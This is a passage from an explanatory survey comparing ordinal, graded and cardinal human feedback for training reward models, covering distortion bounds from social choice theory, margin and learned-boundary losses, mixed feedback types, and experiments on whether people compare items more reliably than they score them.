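where m is the number of strategies. The result requires far more possible queries than strategies or internal states of the model. It holds even if the comparisons are free of error and unlimited in number, and even if the algorithm can request new ones during training.

The proof uses a construction from Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*. A small case shows how the loss arises. Suppose there are 100 strategies, and the queries fall into ten equally large groups that the model can't tell apart. Each group has a different favourite strategy. In one group, the favourite is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. In the other nine, all strategies are worth about 0.01, and the favourite is better by a negligible amount. The best choice is the favourite of the group that cares, with an average value of

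0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

We can't tell from the rankings which group that is. The safest approach is to choose at random among the ten favourites, which gives an average of about 0.019, less than a fifth of the best value. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives about a fiftieth of the best value.

Errors in the comparisons can reveal how strong a preference is, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model, but only if the error rate depends on utility in the right way. Zhao and colleagues consider a version in which the chance of choosing a response is proportional to its utility. The better response is then chosen 75% of the time whether the two are worth 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.03 and 0.01. The answers reveal the ratio of utilities within a query but not how much the query matters, and the loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

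These are worst cases, and nobody knows how many separate strategies a language model has. Zhao and colleagues identify one kind of strategy that they expect to suffer in practice. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning that they stop, question a step and try another route. In the responses of DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, the great majority of backtracks served no purpose. Backtracking is still worthwhile if it occasionally prevents a wrong answer, because the model can't tell beforehand when it will be needed. But a direct solution looks better on most individual problems, so backtracking is a compromise candidate like strategy C.

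To test this, they took 50 questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. They asked another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to choose between the two as a human rater would. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, whether it had detailed instructions or hardly any.

The experiment tests only half of the argument. Because both answers were always correct, it left out the questions on which backtracking would have won the comparison. Preferring the shorter of two correct answers is also sensible. To show that comparisons suppress a useful strategy, the researchers would have to train a model on comparisons from all kinds of questions and measure whether it became less accurate.

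Proponents of this view suggest three remedies. Developers can tell raters not to penalise backtracking, but this works only if the developers already know which strategies are useful. Raters could also declare a tie unless one answer is much better, which would stop small advantages from outvoting large ones. Asking raters for a limited number of magnitudes would help most. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) describes a voting rule that keeps the loss below a fixed factor, however many candidates there are, if the number of questions about magnitudes grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

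### Raters who disagree

The same loss can occur when the voters are people. *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced a measure of it called distortion, which is the highest possible ratio of the best candidate's total utility to that of the candidate the voting rule picks. A distortion of 3 means that the rule can pick a candidate with a third of the best total.

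*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Out of 100 people, 50 prefer A to B and 50 prefer B to A, so a rule might pick either. Suppose it picks A, but the people who prefer A may be almost indifferent and value both options at about 0.5, while those who prefer B value it at 1 and A at 0. The total value is then about 25 for A and 75 for B.

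With more candidates, the losses become much larger. If m is the number of candidates and each voter's utilities sum to 1, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion that grows more slowly than m². Randomized rules can do better, but Boutilier and colleagues proved that their distortion must still grow at least as fast as √m. The Borda count's distortion has no upper limit. Plurality voting has the best guarantee of any deterministic rule, although it counts only first choices and few specialists recommend it.

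Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtained much milder results by assuming that people's answers are partly random. Each rater has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. A number k, the same for everyone, measures how consistently raters choose. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

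(k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

when there are many possible responses, however many raters take part.

For example, suppose k is 5 and about 2.5% of raters value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority chooses A over another response 99.3% of the time, and the majority chooses the other response 51.2% of the time. Together they split evenly on every pair, so the data don't favour any response. But A's average utility is about 0.025, roughly 2.5 times the others' average of about 0.010. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about 40 times as far from an even split, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

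Alipour and Goyal (2026) later proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice this bound. The last column of the table applies this result to the usual reward model, which ranks responses by their Borda scores.

| k | How often a rater chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the usual reward model |
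|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The possible loss increases as raters become more consistent, but it no longer depends on the number of candidates.

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats on average, achieves the best possible guarantee in every row. This strengthens the case for optimising comparisons directly, because the method does better even when the goal is average utility. It also keeps its guarantee when the policy must stay close to the original model, where optimising a reward model can do far worse.

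Gölz and colleagues show this with three responses. A large majority values C at 1, A at 1/k and B at 0, and a tiny minority values only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. The majority almost always prefers C to either alternative, so the minority's votes can decide whether A or B wins more often against C. The reward model then rates B above A. If the original model hardly ever produces C, the trained policy has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B, which almost nobody wants. In such examples, the distortion grows exponentially with k.

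Losses in real data may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured the results against ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28. A version that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. The experiment assumes that the ratings are true utilities, so it can't test that assumption.

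### What defenders of ordinal feedback can reply

All these results compare a policy with the best one, so they depend on a standard for what is best. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that utility may not always be measurable, but say that any discussion of optimality has to assume it exists. A defender of ordinal feedback can reject this assumption. If there is no fact about how much better one answer is than another, a method can't be faulted for failing to recover it.

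This reply is strongest where raters disagree, because adding up their utilities requires comparing one person's with another's. Boutilier and colleagues assume that such comparisons can be made, that cardinal utilities exist, and that the goal is to maximise their sum, but they write that none of these assumptions is valid in all settings. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1951 that comparing utilities between people was impossible. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), when such comparisons are justified remains an open question. Someone who rejects these comparisons can still say that a policy ignores a minority, but not that it achieves only 40% of the possible welfare.

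The reply works less well against Whitfill and Slocum, who derive the utility from a single developer's preferences over whole models. Those preferences are themselves ordinal, and the utility follows from the four conditions on them. Rejecting the utility therefore means rejecting at least one of the conditions. Completeness is an obvious candidate, but a developer who can't say whether the medical fix matters more than two improvements in style has no preferred model for an algorithm to find.

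A developer can also have a clear preference that no reward function can express. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) describes a goal with an unacceptable risk. Any policy that avoids the risk entirely is better than any policy that doesn't. Policies that avoid it are ranked by their average value, and the others only by how likely the bad event is. The paper proves that such problems can have a best policy even though no reward function represents the goal. A developer who would never accept a dangerous medical error, whatever the gain elsewhere, has preferences like these. Any finite penalty for the error would misrepresent them, as the reward of −60 for a patient's death arguably did.

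Another reply is that raters can compare responses to different prompts. The proof of the impossibility theorem assumes that they compare only responses to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, found no theoretical reason for this limit. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions, raters make fewer mistakes when the prompts differ, because the differences in quality are larger on average.

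Comparisons across prompts would help with the medical example, but not enough. Suppose raters place the correct medical answer above all the answers to the other prompts, and the dangerous one below them all. The medical improvement must then be larger than either improvement in style, because it spans both. The ranking still doesn't show whether it is larger than the two combined. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough to pick the best answer to one prompt, but not to decide which prompts should get worse answers so that others can get better ones.

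Raters could instead compare whole sets of changes, for example by choosing between the medical fix and both improvements in style. They could also compare gambles. A rater with the values in the example would give up both improvements in style for any chance above 0.4% of fixing the medical error. Colaço Carr and colleagues restate von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences over all such gambles, if they meet the standard conditions, determine a cardinal utility. Even a stated price is a kind of comparison, since it marks the price above which the rater would rather keep the money.

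Whitfill and Slocum in effect rely on comparisons of this broader kind. In their first experiment, the correct answer was whichever of two models the rater preferred overall, and they list choices between lotteries as a possible alternative to money. Such comparisons would also help with Zhao and colleagues' problem, because a rater who compared two strategies over 50 questions could see that backtracking gives better results overall. They would not help with disagreement between raters, because one person's choices don't show how that person's utility compares with someone else's.

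The practical obstacle to comparing whole models is the effort it takes raters. Whitfill and Slocum could ask raters to choose between models because theirs differed on only three prompts. They estimate that a rater might need weeks to choose between two complete models.

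## The view that graded and mixed feedback is best

A plain comparison shows only which response a rater prefers, while scoring the difference requires an exact number. Some researchers seek a middle ground by letting raters call one response "slightly better" or "much better", by having them sort an agent's behaviour into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", or by combining comparisons with other feedback, such as demonstrations.

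Even two levels of preference would help with the medical example. Suppose raters call the safe medical answer "much better" and each improvement in style "slightly better", and these labels count for 3 points and 1 point. Model A, with the medical improvement, then beats model B, with two improvements in style, by 3 to 2. But the top label covers everything from a clear improvement to a vital one, so with four improvements in style model B would win by 4 to 3, even though the medical improvement is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2.

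### Training on degrees of preference

Let d be the reward of the response the rater prefers minus the reward of the other. The usual Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d), no matter how strong the preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes three ways developers have modified this loss to account for preference strength.

| Method | Loss for one answer | Typical values, strongest preference first |
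|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling | −m · log σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

With a margin of 3, the preferred response's score must lead the other's by 3 more units to reach the same loss as without a margin.

Scaling the loss by preference strength makes one strong preference count as much as three weak ones. If one rater finds A much better than B and another finds B slightly better than A, the unscaled loss gives A and B equal rewards. The scaled loss is smallest when σ(d) = 3/4, where d is A's reward minus B's, so A's reward is about 1.1 higher.

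The loss is smallest when σ(d) = p, so a soft label p sets a target for the gap d. The target is 2.9 for the strongest preference and 0.6 for the weakest. A tie is labeled p = 0.5, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, so its target is 0.

Someone has to choose all the numbers in the last column. Nothing in the data shows that a strong preference should count as much as three weak ones, so the method reintroduces invented rewards in a milder form.

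### The margin in Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (2023) introduced a margin based on how strongly raters preferred one response to another. Raters chose between two responses and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta collected more than a million comparisons and used the margin to train the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of very different responses. Meta found that this could make its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs that differed clearly. On Meta's own helpfulness test, that model agreed with the rater on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones.

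A year later, Meta dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished as the data grew. Meta continued to collect the four levels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta treated the top two as the same and discarded the comparisons rated at the other two.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

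Nvidia researchers compared graded preferences with ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Raters first scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six answers, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons also showed differences that the scores did not reflect.

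The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on this data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the model has to identify the better response.

| Training data | Trained on this data alone | Trained on helpfulness ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | – |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Comparisons with a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
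| Comparisons with scaling | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The margin made no difference on its own, but scaling brought comparisons almost level with ratings. The best model in the table used both formats. These gaps are small, but they don't support the idea that comparisons are better training data than scores. The test is also imperfect, because raters had just scored both responses and may have based their comparison on those scores.

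### Why finer labels can help

Liu and colleagues offer a theory of why finer levels should improve a reward model. They treat each label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first response. They assume only that the labels are right on average, whatever scale the raters use.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. If raters can only choose one or the other, the label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If they can also declare a tie, which counts as 0.5, the label could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. Both kinds of label average 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06. A scale that includes 0.8 as a level could eliminate the variance.

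They proved that finer feedback of this kind never makes it easier for a reward model to fit random noise, and often makes it harder. They also proved that with unlimited data the expected loss is the same for every scale. That would explain why Meta found the margin less useful as its data grew, though Meta's levels recorded how strongly one rater preferred a response, not how many people would prefer it.

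To test the theory, the researchers took pairs from a set of 80,000 and used a large reward model to calculate the share of people who would prefer each response. They then trained two small reward models on four versions of the labels: the exact share, five levels, three levels (with a tie in the middle) and two levels. The table gives the small models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
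|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing ties. On new pairs from the original data set, the four versions were within about half a percentage point of each other. A program produced every label and was designed to meet the assumption, so the experiment shows what finer labels can do if raters use them correctly.

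In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With a quarter to three quarters of the pairs tied, accuracy on RewardBench stayed within two percentage points of the result without ties, and accuracy on the original kind of data rose slightly. Ties were therefore about as useful as clear preferences at these proportions. When every pair was a tie, the model learned nothing, because it could fit the data perfectly by giving all responses the same reward. These results suggest that developers who discard ties are wasting data. Wang and colleagues, for example, left out the 22% of pairs on which their raters' preferences averaged about zero.

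### Learning where one level ends

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces the hand-picked margins with boundaries that the training process learns. It assumes that a rater perceives the reward gap d with some random error and chooses the label according to the interval in which the result falls. If a level covers the interval from b to b′, its probability is

P(level) = σ(b′ − d) − σ(b − d).

Suppose gaps of less than 1 in either direction count as ties, gaps from 1 to 3 as "slightly better" and larger gaps as "much better". If the true gap is 2, the rater will say "slightly better" 46% of the time, "much better" 27% and "tie" 22%, and will prefer the wrong response 5% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and boundaries to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

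The researchers trained three language models on two data sets and tested each on two benchmarks. The version with the same boundaries in both directions beat all three hand-set methods in 7 of the 12 cases. It also predicted preference strength better than the other reward models. On 448 new pairs, it predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. The best results for the other models were 16% and 49%, using boundaries the researchers fitted after training.

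Compared with a plain Bradley-Terry model, the method also reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282, and the average reward gap in those errors from 3.83 to 0.50. The second figure is harder to interpret because some of the reduction may come from a smaller reward scale. The researchers prove that if the rewards already place every label in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and boundaries by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. They therefore added a penalty on large boundaries, which also affects the scale of the rewards.

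### Ratings as ranks

Ratings can also provide order without magnitudes. In rating-based reinforcement learning, a person watches one clip at a time and assigns it to a class. An earlier method by White and colleagues gave each class a fixed range of returns and pulled the predicted return of every clip towards the middle of its class's range. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) propose R4, a method that uses only the order of the classes.

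Suppose the classes are bad (0), neutral (1) and good (2). Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws one clip from each class.
2. The reward model predicts the return of each clip.
3. The program ranks the clips by predicted return, from 0 for the lowest to 2 for the highest.
4. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its class.

If the model ranks the good clip highest but puts the bad clip above the neutral one, the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. Training can't adjust a network through ordinary ranks, because they stay constant until two returns change places, then jump. R4 therefore uses approximate ranks that change smoothly. Returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 might get ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

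Ratings can imply the order of many pairs of clips. If a person rates ten clips good, ten neutral and ten bad, every good clip should rank above every neutral one, and both above every bad one. These 30 ratings give 300 ordered pairs, while 30 comparisons directly order at most 30. The ratings don't order clips within the same class.

Kharyal and colleagues proved that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that score every clip from a higher class above every clip from a lower one. The person's reward function is therefore always among them, which the earlier method could not guarantee. The proof assumes that the person never misclassifies a clip, that the reward model can represent that function, and that the ranking is accurate. A limited ranking error doesn't change the result.

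The guarantee covers only the order of the returns. Returns of 0, 1 and 10 for the bad, neutral and good clips satisfy the same constraints as returns of 0, 9 and 10, so R4 can't distinguish between the two users who ranked three computer programs the same way but disagreed about the gamble.

In the researchers' analysis, R4 fits the average rating that each clip would receive when ratings contain errors. It still learns the right order if better clips have higher average ratings. This part of the analysis ignores the effect of errors on which clips the program draws from each class.

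Tests on six simulated control tasks, with ratings from a program, compared R4 with the earlier rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons. R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods in three tasks and reached a significantly higher final return in four. Each method received the same number of labels. Because each comparison involves two clips, a person would have had to watch twice as many clips to give the comparisons as to give the ratings.

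### Eight people with their own scales

Kharyal and colleagues then recruited eight people to rate clips of a robot arm reaching for a target (Reacher), a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper), or both. Participants chose how many classes to use and could add a new one if they saw a clip worse than any before. They could also skip clips they were unsure about.

Participants used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put just one clip in a class. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have noticed something the true reward leaves out, since their instructions told them to prefer slow, controlled movements of the arm.

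The researchers trained separate reward models on 100 ratings from each participant. In Reacher, R4 achieved an average return of −27.7, compared with −44.6 for the earlier rating method. In Hopper, it achieved 1,410, compared with 724. R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

This is good evidence that a ranking loss can work with uneven ratings from real people. It doesn't show that ratings are better than comparisons, because nobody in the study gave comparisons.

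### Several kinds of feedback

Other researchers combine different kinds of feedback because they think each kind leaves something out. For instance, a comparison between two bad responses doesn't show that both are bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses this by labeling each response in a comparison "good", "normal" or "bad". Its reward model gives every response a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, and the labels direct most of that probability to 7–9 for good responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 1–3 for bad ones.

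The labels changed average accuracy across four general benchmarks by only −0.3 to +0.7 percentage points, depending on the size of the model. An AI system had produced these labels and people had made simple corrections, and the researchers suspect that errors in the labels explain the small effect. On role-playing conversations, which people had labelled in more detail, the labels raised the overall score by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

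Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What it contains | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip | Squared error |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | Bradley-Terry |
| Demonstration | A run by an expert | Bradley-Terry, with the expert's run beating random behaviour |
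| Correction | An improved version of a clip | Bradley-Terry, with the new version beating the old |
| Description | A score for a group of similar situations and actions | Squared error |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two such groups | Bradley-Terry |

They tested these in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and driving tasks, with 10,000 pieces of feedback of each kind. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally did best, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer, where a jointed robot moves through a fluid. Other kinds of feedback did as well as or better than ordinary comparisons across the environments. When the researchers added errors, the rewards learned from descriptions stayed closer to the true reward than those learned from ratings or comparisons.

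The success of descriptions is less surprising given that each one stated the average true reward of a group of similar situations, which is close to providing the reward function itself. A program generated all the feedback, and few people could provide 10,000 such numbers.

Metz and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback and averaged the models' predictions. The average did as well as the best single kind in HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, but no better than a typical single kind in Walker2d, a walking robot.

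### One reward behind all the feedback

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) instead train a single reward model on all kinds of feedback together. For each kind, they specify how probable an answer is under a given reward function. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, and ratings follow a model with learned boundaries, much like the one for graded comparisons. For demonstrations, they assume that an expert is more likely to take actions with a higher long-term value.

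The last kind of feedback is a stop, in which a supervisor interrupts the agent. The chance of a stop at any step is

1 − exp(−λs),

where s is the total value that the agent's mistakes have cost so far, with earlier mistakes possibly counting for less, and λ measures how strict the supervisor is. If λ is 0.1 and s is 5, the chance is 39%.

Training adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to explicitly set how much a rating counts relative to a demonstration. The designer's assumptions still affect the balance, because assuming that experts make fewer mistakes gives their demonstrations more influence.

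The researchers tested the method with simulated feedback in three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks. Each grid world had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 1 demonstration and 256 stops. Acrobot and CartPole had 256 comparisons, 256 ratings, 4 demonstrations and 64 stops, and LunarLander had 256 comparisons, 256 ratings, 32 demonstrations and 256 stops. In the table, returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

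| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Demonstrations | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 41.1 | 80.4 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 58.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 60.4 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 56.6 | 115.7 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

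Comparisons were the best single kind of feedback only in the grid with a trap, and the worst in all three control tasks. Combining all the kinds did at least as well as the best single kind in four of the six tasks. In LunarLander, adding the other feedback made the policy worse than using demonstrations alone. Training on all the feedback together worked much better than averaging separate reward models, which scored 54.9 in the grid with a cliff.

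The combination had an advantage in this test because it included all the feedback used to test each kind separately. Baur and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a fixed total number of samples. In the control tasks, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind. In the grid worlds, using all the samples on one informative kind often worked better than dividing them among several. Equal numbers of samples can still require different amounts of human effort, since a demonstration may take much longer than a rating.

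Mixing several kinds of feedback protected against errors in some of them. In two of the grid worlds, the researchers corrupted one kind at a time without changing the model's assumptions about it. The combination kept at least 90% of its performance when the faulty feedback was comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38–50% when it was demonstrations.

### The problem of a private scale

The main objection to graded feedback is that each added level brings back a difficulty that comparisons were meant to avoid. Two raters who prefer the same response in every pair can still grade those pairs differently, because they may disagree about where "slightly better" ends and "much better" begins.

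Such disagreements can be large. In the Nvidia data, raters' agreement on both the direction and strength of their preferences was 0.489, on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropping pairs on which raters still disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average. This filtering makes the training data cleaner, but the higher score can't show that raters share a scale, because the filtering removed many of the cases in which they don't.

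Learned boundaries solve part of the problem. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports a test that shifted labels by one level to imitate raters with a different standard. Even with every label shifted, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. But the model learns one set of boundaries for everyone, so it can correct a bias that all raters share more easily than differences between them. The test also measured only whether the model chose the better response, not whether it correctly predicted how strong the preference was.

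R4 avoided the problem in its human study by never mixing participants' ratings. A 3 is the top class for someone who uses four classes numbered from 0, but a poor one for someone who uses twelve. Pooling the raw numbers would rank the first person's favourite clips below many that the second thought mediocre. A safer method would apply the ranking constraints only to clips rated by the same person, though it would lose any information about how one person's "good" compares with another's.

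Liu and colleagues suggest defining each label by the share of people who would prefer the response. Under their proposed guideline, "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer it. This gives all raters the same scale, but it measures how many people share a preference instead of how strong it is. Correcting a spelling mistake would earn the top label because nearly everyone would prefer the corrected response, even if only slightly.

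## Whether people compare more reliably than they score

The usual case for comparisons depends on people ranking outcomes more faithfully than they score them. Researchers have tested this by having people judge the same items in both formats. Most results favour comparisons, but often by a small margin, and a few favour scores.

### Why scores might be unreliable

A person who scores an outcome has to decide what each number means, and people decide differently. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to score from 1 to 5 how well captions described images. For one caption, six gave a 1 or a 2 and two gave a 5.

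A rater's personal scale does limited harm if it stays fixed, because researchers can standardise the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. Standardising doesn't help if the scale drifts, for example because a rater becomes more generous after reading ten poor summaries. It also doesn't help if a rater gives nearly everything a 4, because those scores barely distinguish between the summaries.

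People are bad at judging items one at a time. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) describes experiments in which listeners heard single tones and identified each by a number. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three different ones, but they often made mistakes when there were five or more. Spreading the tones over a wider range of pitches hardly helped, although people can hear the difference between two such tones played one after the other.

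*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) offers the explanation that people have no lasting internal scale for such magnitudes. On this account, they judge how much each item differs from the previous one and adjust their last answer accordingly. If so, scoring an item means comparing it with the previous one and then converting the difference into a number. Participants in these experiments are usually told the right answer after each item, but someone scoring essays is not, so their scale can drift without being corrected.

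*Ratings are Overrated!* (Yannakakis and Martínez, 2015) argues that questionnaires about emotions and opinions should ask people to rank options rather than rate them. But comparing has its own difficulties, since a person has to keep two items in mind and may have to weigh several differences between them.

### Seven tasks in two formats

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 people for each task and randomly assigned each person to score or to compare. In one task, scorers estimated the ages of ten people from photographs, while comparers saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person.

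To measure both formats the same way, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same person was higher. They counted a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so for those tasks the error is how often people disagreed with each other. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
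|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle in a box | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between US cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

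Comparing produced fewer errors in every task, though the advantage ranged from 2 percentage points for taglines to 29 for city distances.

The result undermines a natural argument for always collecting scores, because that argument assumes that a comparison derived from two scores is as accurate as one the person would have made directly. According to the argument, scores are always at least as useful as comparisons because they can be converted into comparisons, and the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that this conversion cannot add information.

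Suppose one circle fills 40% of its box and another fills 44%. If a person scores each circle by estimating its percentage, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points, ranking the circles by those scores gives the wrong order 29% of the time. Someone who sees both circles at once may judge the difference between them with a standard deviation of only 2 points, and would then get the order wrong 2% of the time. Converting the scores into comparisons can't recover this more accurate judgement, because the scores never contained it. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one.

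Differences in how people use the scale can't explain the extra errors, because the researchers converted each person's scores into comparisons separately. Someone who overestimates every age by five years still puts the photographs in the right order. The errors must come from something that changes from one answer to the next, such as drift, rounding or a lapse of attention.

In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) later checked whether the difference between the formats could be due to chance. They used six of the tasks, leaving out the circles, with 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted ones. They measured how much the two sets of answers differed, then repeatedly shuffled answers between the sets to see how often chance alone produced a difference at least as large. The p-value was 0.003.

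This is good evidence that the two formats produce different answers, but the test doesn't show which is more accurate. It also treats all the answers as independent, although each person gave several, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

Comparing was a faster way to get through a set of items, but not clearly a faster way to collect answers. There was one comparison for every two items, so comparers gave half as many answers as scorers did. In the age task, a comparison took about 6 seconds and a score took 7. For taglines, a comparison took about 50 seconds and a score about 34.

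### Less noise against less information

Even an accurate comparison provides less information than a numerical estimate. Suppose a judge makes errors of the same size whether estimating the gap between two items or only saying which is better. Under Thurstone's model, when the items are nearly equal, about 1.6 comparisons provide as much information about the gap as one numerical estimate. When the gap is twice the standard deviation of the judge's error, it takes about 8 comparisons. At three times, it takes about 69, because the judge almost always picks the same item.

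Shah and colleagues proved a more general result about this trade-off. Suppose people give n answers, spread evenly over d items. If s is the standard deviation of the noise in a score, the best method has a worst-case average squared error per item of

d·s²/n.

For comparisons with noise c, the error lies between

0.0008κ · d·c²/n and (5/κ²) · d·c²/n,

where κ = Φ(2B/c) · (1 − Φ(2B/c)). Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and B is the furthest that any item's value can lie from the average.

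The factor d/n appears in all three expressions, so once there are enough answers, which format is better depends on how noisy the answers are in each, not on the number of items or answers. Comparing is certain to be better if s² is greater than (5/κ²)·c², and scoring is certain to be better if s² is less than 0.0008κ·c².

These thresholds are too far apart to settle most practical cases. Since κ can't exceed 1/4, the guarantee for comparing requires scores to have at least 80 times the noise variance of comparisons. Shah and colleagues recommend first collecting a few answers in each format on items with known values, and comparing only if the noise is low enough.

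They also tested combining several people's answers. For three tasks, they repeatedly drew five scorers and five comparers at random and estimated every item's value from each group's answers. Rank correlation is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
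| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks and better estimates of the values in two, even though the comparers gave fewer answers. The researchers improved the value estimates from comparisons somewhat by rescaling each set of estimates to match the true highest and lowest values.

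The original figures need some caution because a later paper on the same experiments, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), gives different results for several tasks. For city distances, the scoring error is 20% instead of 46%, and the time is 144 seconds instead of 305. For taglines, scoring does slightly better, with 42% disagreement against 44% for comparing. Comparing still has a lower error rate in the other six tasks, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

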